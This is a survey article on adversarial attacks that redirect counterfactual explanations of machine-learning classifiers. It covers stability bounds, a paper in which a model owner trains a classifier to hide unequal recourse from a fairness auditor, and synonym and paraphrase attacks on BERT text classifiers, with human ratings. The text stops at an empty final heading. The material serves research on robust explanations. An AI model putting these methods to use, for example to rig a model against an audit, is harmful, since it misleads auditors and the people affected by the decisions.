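# Semantic adversarial attacks on counterfactual and recourse explanations

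## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does it mean to attack one?

A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision of a machine-learning classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse") by presenting a slightly altered version of the input that the classifier puts in a different category. In a semantic adversarial attack on such an explanation, someone rewords or slightly alters the input so that the explanation changes but the input's meaning and the classifier's decision stay the same. Research on these attacks draws on two older fields: explainable AI, which develops ways to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, and adversarial machine learning, which studies how small changes to an input can mislead a model.

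Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, borrowed counterfactuals from philosophy and proposed that institutions could use them to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In their standard example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan and told that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the classifier, which may have millions of internal variables. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one next time. One refusal can have several counterfactuals, since the same applicant might also have been approved for a smaller loan.

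El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, apply the same idea to text. Their classifier sorts restaurant reviews by sentiment. A conventional explanation of a negative classification highlights the word "slow", but the reader has to guess whether the classifier responded to the adjective's meaning or the sentence's structure. Highlighting also cannot point to words missing from the review. A counterfactual explanation instead rewrites the review. For example, it might change "the service was slow" to "the service was quick", which the classifier marks as positive. El Zini and Awad imagine a business using such rewrites as suggestions for what to improve.

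### How an explainer finds a counterfactual

Most methods solve some version of one optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for a candidate counterfactual, $f(c)$ for the score that the target classifier gives it, and $y^*$ for the score that would bring the desired decision. In the form that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the counterfactual is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(c)-y^*)^2 + d(x,c).$$

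The first term is a loss that is large when the score of $c$ is far from the desired score. The second is the distance between $c$ and the original input. $\lambda$ weights the first term relative to the second. The search solves for $c$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

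For the distance they suggest a weighted sum over the features $k$ of the input,

$$d(x,c)=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature $k$ usually varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap where people differ a great deal anyway. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that alter a few features and leave the rest alone, and such solutions are easier to explain.

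The choice of distance can change the counterfactual, even for the same person and model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. For one student with an average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a slightly above-average result. They then looked for a counterfactual that would bring the prediction down to exactly average. With an ordinary squared distance, they got a grade-point average of 1.5 and a nearly unchanged exam score. When they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, they got an average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

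The explainer is the method that takes an input $x$ and returns a counterfactual for it, written $A(x)$. Recourse is the change a person would have to make to get from $x$ to $A(x)$. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, define the cost of recourse as the distance $d(x,A(x))$. They concede that this is an ad hoc stand-in for real effort, which is hard to compute. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the classifier's decision. Recourse usually must also be something a person can act on. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of advice to change one's age from 50 to 25, which an explainer for recourse has to rule out. El Zini and Awad use "counterfactual" and "recourse" interchangeably, so not every text their explainers return is something a person could act on.

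### Latent space and the data manifold

Distance is harder to define for text than for incomes. One option is to count edited words, but replacing "slow" with either "sluggish" or "quick" changes one word, and only the second reverses the meaning. The other option is to compare the numerical vectors in which a neural network encodes its inputs. These vectors lie in a latent space, and in a good one, texts with similar meanings are near one another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that meaning in the higher layers of a network seems to belong to the space as a whole and not to its individual units. Many current classifiers also work in a latent space. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes how an encoder maps the input into the space and a final layer draws the decision boundary through it. El Zini and Awad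 measure closeness in meaning by comparing vectors from GPT-2, an early language model, and admit that the quality of the measurement depends on the encoder.

The data manifold is the region of the input space where realistic examples lie. Closeness to the manifold is called plausibility, and the objective above does not enforce it. In the law-school experiment, some counterfactuals found with the unscaled distance had a grade-point average of 8.4 or −1.6. They satisfied the formula, but no student could have those averages. For text, the equivalent is a string of words that flips the sentiment score but that no customer would write.

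A latent space is a system of coordinates, and not every point in it corresponds to a realistic text. It is easy to confuse with the manifold because many methods use a latent space to try to stay on the manifold.

### The attack, stated formally

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) set the pattern for attacking an explanation in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They attacked feature-importance maps, which show the pixels that counted most towards an image classifier's decision. Their attack searches for the perturbation that changes the map as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ or altering the predicted label.

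An attack on a counterfactual explainer needs two substitutions. The counterfactual takes the place of the importance map, and a limit on the change in meaning takes the place of the limit on pixels. Given $x$, the attacker looks for an $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; d\big(A(x),A(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x,x')\le\epsilon,\;\; \hat y(x')=\hat y(x),$$

where $m$ measures how far a human reader would judge the meaning to have shifted and $\hat y$ is the classifier's decision. Suppose a review complains of slow service and small portions, and the explainer answers with a version in which the service is quick. If the attacker writes "sluggish" for "slow" and the explainer now answers with a version in which the portions are generous, the attack has worked.

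Comparing explainers also requires accounting for how much the input moved, so the stability ratio divides the distance between the two counterfactuals by the distance between the two inputs, $d(A(x),A(x'))/d(x,x')$. El Zini and Awad count an explainer as stable if this ratio stays below a fixed bound for every $x'$ near $x$. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) defines a nearly identical condition, $(\epsilon,k)$-robustness, which requires that for any two inputs with the same decision and closer than $\epsilon$, the counterfactuals lie at most $k$ times as far apart as the inputs. El Zini and Awad's inequality doesn't require the two inputs to have the same decision, so a high ratio may mean only that $x'$ crossed the decision boundary, in which case the explainer was right to return a different counterfactual.

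With two classes, if $x$ and $x'$ receive the same decision, any valid counterfactual for $x'$ is also valid for $x$, because the classifier gives it the opposite decision from both. So a successful attack need not produce false advice. In the review example, generous portions really would have turned the review positive. The attacker influences which of several true explanations the reader sees, and therefore how hard the advice is to follow and where it directs attention.

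### How this differs from an ordinary adversarial example

The best-known attacks in machine learning aim at the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's prediction error, can make the network misclassify it. Anyone who sets the formula for such a perturbation beside the formula for a counterfactual will notice that they are the same, and Wachter and colleagues remarked on it themselves, calling the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out conditions under which the two are mathematically equivalent.)

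Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses a loan application to show how the two differ. In the counterfactual, the applicant would have received the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. In the adversarial example, she would have received it by claiming two more pets than she owns. Both changes flip the decision, but the second leaves her creditworthiness unchanged, so the new decision is wrong. Freiesleben treats this misclassification as one of two distinguishing marks. The other is that a counterfactual should be as close to the input as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to succeed. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also accept that the two are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the altered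 features mean.

*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) considers a bank where human experts review the model's score before the final decision. An applicant who follows advice like that in the two-pets example will satisfy the model but be rejected by the experts. Useful recourse therefore has to change the correct answer as well as the predicted one.

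An attack on the explainer differs from both.

| | Meaning of the input | Classifier's decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Changes openly | Changes | Is the altered input itself |
| Ordinary adversarial example | Stays the same | Changes, wrongly | Plays no part |
| Attack on the explainer | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

The middle column shows why Ghorbani and colleagues think attacks on explanations might be especially hard to detect, since monitoring for odd decisions would not reveal them. The boundary with the first row is less firm, because a counterfactual can itself be used to attack the classifier. El Zini and Awad give the example of hate-speech filters, where the counterfactual for a blocked post effectively shows how to get it through. They stress that their own experiment targets the explainer instead.

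### Three kinds of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings in this literature, and a result about one may reveal little about another. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and separates these meanings. Let $M$ be the classifier and $c$ a counterfactual for the input $x$.

Robustness against input changes, or input robustness, requires that two similar inputs with the same decision receive similar counterfactuals. The attack defined above is meant to break this property.

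A lender may retrain the classifier while the applicant is still working on the advice. Robustness against model changes requires that if $M$ becomes $M'$ and the change is sufficiently small, then $M'(c) = M(c)$, so an applicant who was told to earn £55,000 and now does should still get the loan. Studies differ on how small the change must be. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) finds that published scores for this property are not comparable, because each method assumes a different set of possible future classifiers.

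A counterfactual is robust to noisy execution if it still works when people follow it imperfectly. If the counterfactual calls for a raise of £5,342.04, few applicants will obtain exactly that sum, so the decision $M(c+\sigma)$ should equal $M(c)$ for a small deviation $\sigma$. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) reports that such deviations can make recourse very hard or impossible to achieve, even when no worst-case adversary chooses them.

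Jiang and colleagues list a fourth kind, model multiplicity, where several equally accurate classifiers exist for one task and the counterfactual should hold for more than one of them. All the kinds except input robustness concern validity, or whether a given piece of advice still works. Input robustness concerns whether two pieces of advice are similar, even though both may work, so an explainer could pass every validity test and still lack input robustness. Input robustness has also received much less attention. Of the 35 methods that Jiang and colleagues tabulate, 18 address model changes and five address input changes.

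### Who would attack, and with what knowledge

The applicant is the obvious candidate for the attacker. She controls her own input and sees the decision and the counterfactual, but probably nothing else. She can get easier recourse by describing her circumstances in several equivalent ways, collecting the counterfactuals, and following the easiest. She does not have to lie, and the easiest counterfactual remains valid for her original application.

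The model's owner can see everything, including the classifier's weights, and can shape the classifier in advance. The owner attacks in order to pass an inspection. Slack and colleagues simulate an owner whose classifier seems to offer men and women equally difficult recourse when an auditor checks, but offers men a much easier route once the owner shifts their recorded age by half a year.

A third party, such as a competitor or an intermediary who handles the text on its way to the classifier, gains by misdirecting someone else. A restaurant that plans its spending around counterfactual reviews could fix the wrong thing. In the medical case that Ghorbani and colleagues describe, a doctor might use an explanation to decide where to take a biopsy. An outsider with access to the training data could also tamper with it. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma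 and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make recourse harder for one person, a subgroup or everybody. Unlike the attack defined above, this one changes the classifier.

An attacker's method depends on what they know about the model. Ghorbani and colleagues compute gradients, the directions in which a small change to the image alters the importance map fastest, which requires access to the network's internals. An attacker who can only submit texts and read the answers has to try paraphrases one after another and keep whichever changes the counterfactual most. This is slower, but it requires only the access an ordinary customer has.

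There may also be no attacker. Leofante and Potyka start from two similar users who expect similar explanations. A customer who happens to write "sluggish" where another wrote "slow" gets the redirected explanation. How much this damages people's trust is unknown. None of the studies Jiang and colleagues surveyed had tested how unstable counterfactuals affect users.

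## How can a small change in the input redirect the explanation?

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as its input, refuses every applicant strictly between 0 and 10, and accepts everyone else. The nearest accepted input is 0 for an applicant at 4.9 and 10 for an applicant at 5.1. Both are refused and both would have to move by 4.9, but in opposite directions. Their inputs differ by 0.2 and their counterfactuals by 10, so the stability ratio is 50. For applicants at 4.99 and 5.01 it is 500, and it grows without limit as the two move closer together.

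The explanation jumped even though the explainer found the exact nearest counterfactual both times. Leofante and Potyka prove that this can happen with any number of features. They take a classifier that rejects everything inside a ball of radius $r$ and consider two inputs on opposite sides of the centre, $x$ and $-x$. The nearest counterfactuals lie $2r$ apart however close the inputs are, so no choice of $\epsilon$ and $k$ can satisfy their robustness condition. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes defining recourse as the nearest counterfactual as still a popular choice in research on the fairness and long-term effects of recourse.

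A different rule for choosing the counterfactual would not remove the problem. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no method that gives one explanation per input can both point to recourse wherever it is within reach and change smoothly with the input. The line example shows why. Suppose an applicant can move by at most 6. At 3 the only way out is down, and at 7 the only way out is up. If the explanation is a signed number, negative for down and positive for up, then changing smoothly between 3 and 7 means passing through zero. An applicant at that point gets no direction, although an exit is within reach. To give every applicant between 3 and 7 a correct direction, the explanation must jump from down to up somewhere. The paper shows that this conflict already arises for quadratic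 models, and the line example is one if the score is $x(x-10)$ and applicants are accepted at zero or above. Linear models escape it because they have a single flat boundary.

### What an exact explainer cannot do

The advice can jump, but its cost cannot. Let $x$ and $x'$ receive the same decision, and let $A$ return the nearest counterfactual. Since $A(x)$ is also valid for $x'$, the nearest counterfactual for $x'$ can be no farther away than $A(x)$ is, and so

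$$d(x',A(x'))\;\le\; d(x',A(x))\;\le\; d(x,x')+d(x,A(x)).$$

Leofante and Potyka state this as a lemma. If the input moves by 0.2, the cost of recourse changes by at most 0.2.

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same kind of reasoning to limit the jump itself. If the input moves by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$d(A(x),A(x'))\;\le\;2\epsilon+2\,d(x,A(x)).$$

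In the line example, the bound is $0.4+9.8=10.2$ and the actual jump is 10, so the bound is nearly tight. The bound also means that an applicant who only just missed acceptance cannot receive very different advice after a tiny change. Applicants are at risk if they are far from every boundary and about equally far from two of them. On the line, a shift of 0.2 can redirect only applicants within 0.2 of the midpoint, a band that covers 4 percent of the refused range.

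Artelt and colleagues motivate their work with two financially similar applicants, one of whom needs a minor rise in income while the other needs a major rise and several other improvements. For this to happen, either the explainer must be inexact or its distance must be a poor measure of effort.

### Local minima

Jiang and colleagues note that exact search is practical only for certain types of classifier. For neural networks, most methods use a hill-climbing explainer, which starts at some point, usually the input itself, and improves the objective in small steps until no small step helps. It stops at a local minimum, and a much better counterfactual may exist elsewhere.

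If the exits stay at 0 and 10 but the classifier's score is lowest at 2 and rises steadily on both sides, a search that gives the score enough weight will follow it uphill. From 1.9 it moves down and stops at 0, a distance of 1.9. From 2.1 it moves up and stops only at 10, a distance of 7.9, although 0 is only 2.1 away. The search stays at 10 because a small step back would save a little distance but lose the acceptance. In the earlier example, the same shift of 0.2 reversed the advice without changing the distance, but here it also makes the recommended change about four times as large.

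A large change in cost is therefore a sign that the explainer missed a lower-cost counterfactual, but a change in direction alone is not. The random restarts in Wachter and colleagues' method can find some of the counterfactuals that would otherwise be missed. However, Slack and colleagues describe starting the search at the input as common practice, and they designed an attack that exploits it.

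### A classifier trained to mislead its auditor

In the attack sketched in the previous section, a model's owner passes a fairness audit but can still give one group easier recourse. The auditor runs a known explainer on refused applicants and compares the average cost of recourse for a protected group (one that has historically suffered discrimination) with the average for everyone else. The owner adds a small, fixed perturbation $\delta$ to the data of favoured applicants, such as the half-year shift in men's recorded age described earlier.

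Slack and colleagues train the classifier and the perturbation together, in two stages. They begin by searching for $\delta$ and the network's weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big(f(x+\delta)-1\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\,d(x,x+\delta),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}$ is the average over refused members of the favoured group. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ keeps the classifier accurate. The middle term pushes the perturbed inputs towards a score of 1, which means acceptance, and the last keeps $\delta$ small. The explainer plays no part yet.

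After 10,000 steps they freeze $\delta$ and adjust the weights for 15 more steps, now minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\,d\big(x,A(x+\delta)\big)+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prot}}\,d\big(x,A(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\,d\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The new middle term makes recourse cheap for favoured applicants once $\delta$ has been added. The squared difference makes the two groups' costs equal when nobody adds it, and those are the costs the auditor measures. (A side condition requires the perturbed cost to stay below the protected group's cost.)

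In the second stage, adjusting the weights requires knowing how the counterfactual would move if they changed, which is hard to calculate because the counterfactual comes from a separate search. Slack and colleagues calculate this movement from the fact that the slope of the explainer's objective is zero wherever the search has converged, so they do not need access to the explainer's internal steps. The owner still has to know which explainer the auditor uses. They leave open whether an attack tuned to one explainer would fool another.

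They attacked four hill-climbing explainers:

- Wachter's method, with the weighted sum of absolute differences given in the previous section.
- A sparse variant, which uses the plain sum of absolute differences plus the squared distance.
- Prototypes, which also pulls the counterfactual towards the nearest real example that the classifier accepts, in order to keep it realistic.
- DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for differing from one another. Here it produced four, and the closest one counted.

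The classifiers were neural networks with four layers of 200 units, and there were two datasets. Communities and Crime describes American communities by 99 demographic and economic features, and the network predicts whether a community has violent crime. Majority-Black communities are the protected group, and a low-risk rating is the desired outcome. German Credit describes loan applicants. Women are the protected group, and the explainers could change seven numerical features.

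The table gives the average costs that Slack and colleagues report. Costs can be compared within a row but not necessarily between rows, because the explainers use different distances. The last column gives the reduction as they define it, which is the favoured group's ordinary cost divided by its cost with $\delta$.

| Data and explainer | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group with δ | Printed reduction | Recalculated |
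|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 20.1× |
| Crime, sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| Crime, prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× | 2.7× |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 4.5× |
| Credit, Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| Credit, sparse variant | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| Credit, prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2× | 3.0× |
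| Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0× | 2.0× |

The printed reductions on Communities and Crime follow from the costs, apart from rounding, but several on German Credit do not. The first three on German Credit match the protected group's cost divided by the perturbed cost, which is not the quantity the paper defines. The prototypes row is the most doubtful, because the paper prints a gap of 0.06 between the groups, while the costs give 3.47. If the favoured group's cost were about 10.5 instead of 13.98, both the printed gap and the printed reduction would be correct, so 13.98 may be a misprint. Despite these discrepancies, the perturbation still cuts the cost on German Credit roughly in half.

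The manipulation lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, for the sparse variant on Communities and Crime. The perturbations were also mostly small. For Wachter's method on the crime data, the changes to all 99 features added up to 0.80 standard deviations. On German Credit, however, the totals were 2.50 for the sparse variant and 2.21 for prototypes. If spread evenly over seven features, that is about a third of a standard deviation each, which a loan officer might well notice. In a further test on the Adult census data, with 33,000 records, the attack on DiCE cut the cost of recourse by a factor of 2.1.

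### What the 20-fold reduction means

The distances in the fourth column are measured from the original input $x$, not the perturbed one. Since the classifier rejects $x$ and accepts $A(x+\delta)$, that counterfactual is also valid for $x$. The favoured communities therefore already had a valid counterfactual at an average distance of 1.76, but the explainer, starting from $x$, returned one at an average distance of 35.31. The perturbation moved the start of the search to a point from which the explainer found the nearer counterfactual.

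Part of the ratio comes from the manipulated network's high cost without $\delta$. On an ordinary network trained on the same data, Wachter's method gave the favoured group an average cost of 19.11. The manipulated network nearly doubled that, because its training also had to equalise the two groups' costs. The perturbed cost of 1.76 is about 11 times lower than the ordinary network's 19.11.

These results are limited to a rigged classifier, one trained together with the perturbation $\delta$. When Slack and colleagues added the same perturbations to inputs for ordinary networks, the average cost changed by about 15 percent or less in seven of eight cases. The exception was the prototypes method on German Credit, where the cost fell from 17.25 to 11.77. On the crime data, the cost usually went up. This control shows that $\delta$ works mainly on the network it was trained with. It doesn't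 show that ordinary networks are stable, because nobody searched for perturbations that would work on them, and the recommended changes can differ even when their average cost stays the same.

The attack also does not hold the decision fixed. The training term $(f(x+\delta)-1)^2$ pushes the perturbed input towards acceptance, and Slack and colleagues state that $x+\delta$ should itself be a counterfactual. When this succeeds, the search starts from a point that the classifier already accepts, so it needs to move little, if at all. This is closer to an ordinary adversarial example, which the explainer then reports as advice, than to the attack defined in the previous section. The paper's tables do not include the number of perturbed inputs that crossed the boundary, so we cannot attribute the 20-fold figure to an attack that leaves the decision unchanged.

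### Did realism protect the explainer?

Slack and colleagues suggest that Wachter's method fared worst because its objective is so simple, and they contrast it with prototypes, which takes closeness to the data manifold into account. Their own sparse variant has no term for realism, yet it resisted about as well as prototypes, with a reduction of 2.3 against 2.6 on the crime data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that explainers that search among realistic examples would be harder to attack.

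With the paper's settings, the distance function for prototypes is exactly that of the sparse variant plus a realism term, which pulls the counterfactual towards a real example. The two perturbations on the crime data also had the same total size, 0.46. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the realism term, and on this evidence the term adds no protection. The squared distance, which both explainers have and Wachter's method lacks, is a more likely source of protection because it penalizes distant counterfactuals disproportionately. But Wachter's method also weights its features differently, and no experiment in the paper separates the two effects.

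A check for unrealistic advice would not have exposed the attack either. In the same experiments, the counterfactuals found after adding $\delta$ were less often outliers than those found without it. (The paper also tries several defences, of which adding random noise to the starting point was the most consistent.)

### Ordinary classifiers

Artelt and colleagues studied classifiers that had not been tampered with. They measure local instability, the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a randomly perturbed copy of it. For a linear classifier with $n$ features, they prove that adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every feature moves the nearest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of $n-1$. They call this growth with the number of features a curse of dimensionality. However, the same noise moves the input itself by an expected squared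 distance of $n$. The nearest counterfactual on a flat boundary is the point directly opposite the input, so only the part of the noise parallel to the boundary moves it, and it never moves farther than the input does.

The experiments covered three standard datasets (wines, breast-cancer diagnoses and handwritten digits) and three kinds of classifier: softmax regression, decision trees, and a method that compares each input with a few learned examples. With the same Gaussian noise, the median shift in the nearest counterfactual, measured as the sum of absolute changes over all features, was 9.25 to 10.16 on the wine data, 23.34 to 24.05 on the cancer data and 53.71 to 57.66 on the digits. Local minima are a less likely cause of these shifts because the search for a counterfactual was a constrained mathematical program rather than hill-climbing from the input.

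Those numbers are close to the distances the inputs moved. Gaussian noise of variance 1 shifts a feature by about 0.8 on average, so the inputs moved by roughly 10 in the wine data (13 features), 24 in the cancer data (30 features) and 51 in the digits data (64 features). The typical stability ratio was therefore close to 1, which means there was almost no amplification in the usual case on these datasets. However, jumps should be rare, judging by the line example, and a median is little help in detecting rare jumps.

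Artelt and colleagues also tested plausible counterfactuals, which have to lie where the training data are dense. These moved less in every combination of data and classifier. On the wine data, the median movement fell to between 1.74 and 2.42, a drop of about three quarters or more. On the cancer data and the digits, the improvement was only 4 to 14 percent. Requiring plausibility helped consistently here, unlike with the rigged networks, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the data. A counterfactual that hardly moves when the input moves by 10 may also barely depend on the input, which raises a question about faithfulness.

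The perturbation in these experiments could change the decision. When it did, the explainer searched for a change that would return the input to its original class, so some of the measured distance may come from inputs crossing the decision boundary. The later *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) avoids this problem by defining robustness only over perturbed inputs that keep the same prediction. Jiang and colleagues report that its method has lower local instability than traditional methods.

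Leofante and Potyka also kept the class fixed. They trained small neural networks, ran DiCE on an input and on a slightly noisy copy, and compared the two sets of up to five counterfactuals by matching each counterfactual with its nearest neighbour in the other set. On a diabetes dataset, the counterfactuals lay 1.06 from the input on average, and the sets differed by 0.18. On data about the popularity of online news, the average distance was 1.47 and the difference was 0.61. A complete reversal like the one on the line would move a single counterfactual by about twice its distance from the input. The typical change was much smaller, though on the news data it was still two fifths of the average distance. Some of the change may not be due to the input, because a search that uses randomness can return different counterfactuals for the same input.

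All of these measurements on ordinary classifiers use random noise. An attacker would search for the inputs and directions that change the explanation most, which neither Artelt and colleagues nor Leofante and Potyka did. Their averages describe how much explanations can be expected to differ between two similar applicants, and probably understate how much an attacker could change an explanation.

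## What counts as a change that keeps the meaning?

The limit on $m(x,x')$ in the formal definition of the attack depends on a human judgement of meaning. No program can compute that judgement exactly, so every attack approximates it with some measurement. A poor measurement allows changes to the input that should change the explanation.

Edit distance, the number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another, does even worse than a count of edited words. "Quick" is five edits from "slow" but six from "sluggish", so the opposite counts as closer than the synonym. "The kitchen is now open" and "the kitchen is not open" differ by a single letter. Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *SPAT* that pixel distance has the same defect. It treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours. Changing someone's hair from black to red alters the pixels enormously,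 but the result is still an ordinary photograph of a person. Noise added directly to the pixels can leave something that no longer looks like a face.

An attack on a classifier can use a weaker requirement. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the altered text be close to the original and have the same correct label, as judged by a hypothetical oracle that is always right. That is not enough for an attack on an explainer. A review complaining of cold soup and one complaining of slow service have the same correct label, but nobody would expect the same counterfactual for both.

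*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements into four groups and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Writing "winter's day" breaks the requirement on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A heavily misspelled version has too little character overlap with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect tampering.

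### Ways of altering a text

The same group's toolkit paper, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), breaks every attack on a language classifier into four parts. A transformation generates candidate texts, constraints filter them, a goal function checks whether the attack succeeded, and a search method chooses which candidates to try next. The toolkit rebuilds 16 published attacks from these parts. In its opening example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" turns a 99 percent positive classification into a 100 percent negative one.

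Synonym substitution is the most common way to generate candidates. Some attacks look words up in a thesaurus, while others take a word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Ordinary vectors place words with opposite meanings close together because they occur in similar contexts, so attackers prefer counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Even with these vectors, a loose distance limit brings in words that are not close synonyms, so Wang and colleagues, who use such neighbours for a defence, take at most ten per word within a distance of 0.5. TextFooler, a widely used attack of this kind, also requires the replacement to be the same part of speech and the old and new sentences to have similar vectors from a sentence encoder (a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector).

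A language model can also supply the replacements. The attack BAE hides a word and has BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, predict words that could go there. These predictions fit the sentence better than a thesaurus entry might, but they can change its meaning. In "the service was ___", for example, "excellent" fits as well as "slow" does. BAE relies on the sentence encoder and a part-of-speech filter to remove such candidates.

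Whole-sentence paraphrase changes a sentence's structure as well as its words. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) describes networks that rewrite a sentence to fit a given syntactic pattern, and an attack that changes its style, for example from a social-media post to biblical prose. A true paraphrase keeps the meaning by definition, but it is hard to establish that a generated sentence is one. Word-by-word filters don't help when the words of the two sentences no longer correspond one to one. Researchers have studied these attacks far less than word substitution.

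An attacker can also misspell words by swapping, dropping or adding letters, or by imitating typing errors, under a limit on edit distance or on the number of words changed. Tonni and colleagues show a review in which "graced" becomes "gaced". A human reader can easily restore the word, so the meaning survives, but the classifier may no longer recognise it. An explainer that fails on "gaced" has a spelling problem that a spell-checker could fix, and the failure is little evidence about how it handles meaning.

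### What human readers make of the changes

The filters let through many changes that people would not accept. Morris and colleagues tested two synonym attacks, GeneticAttack (2018) and TextFooler (2019), by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that the researchers had set. These averages do not show what share of the changes readers rejected. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", for example. A grammar checker also found more errors after the change than before in 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's.

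Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. They required a cosine similarity (which is 1 when two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.9 between the vectors of swapped words and 0.98 between those of whole sentences. They also added the grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT classifiers.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
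|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the classifiers' apparent fragility disappeared once the changes had to keep the meaning. The limit on word vectors caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3 percent back to 74.6 percent. Strict limits presumably also reject some good synonyms, so the low success rates may understate how fragile the classifiers are.

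Tonni and colleagues measured whether sentences looked altered, not whether they kept their meaning. They showed annotators film-review sentences one at a time, without the original for comparison, and asked them to rate each from 1 (certainly written by a human and unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer).

| Text | Kind of change | Mean suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | None | 2.05 |
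| GeneticAttack | Synonyms | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 2.24 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | Misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE | Language-model replacements | 2.68 |

Annotators gave a suspicion rating of 4 or 5 to 27 percent of the altered sentences and 17 percent of the untouched ones. They found synonym attacks barely more suspicious than human writing, although GeneticAttack had done badly on the test of meaning, so a sentence can read naturally even when its meaning has changed. Automatic similarity scores didn't predict suspicion either, as their correlation with the human ratings was between −0.14 and 0.02 across eleven common metrics.

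The human evidence is not consistent. Tonni and colleagues report that an earlier survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, covering nine word-level attacks, found that people judged 60 percent of altered texts and 21 percent of originals to be computer-altered. They suggest that their own data come close to this if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. But 61 percent of their unaltered sentences were also suspicious by that measure, so the match is superficial. The earlier survey's results on labels are more relevant to meaning. For five of the nine attacks, people would probably assign the wrong label to more than a quarter of the altered texts.

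### From attacking the decision to attacking the explanation

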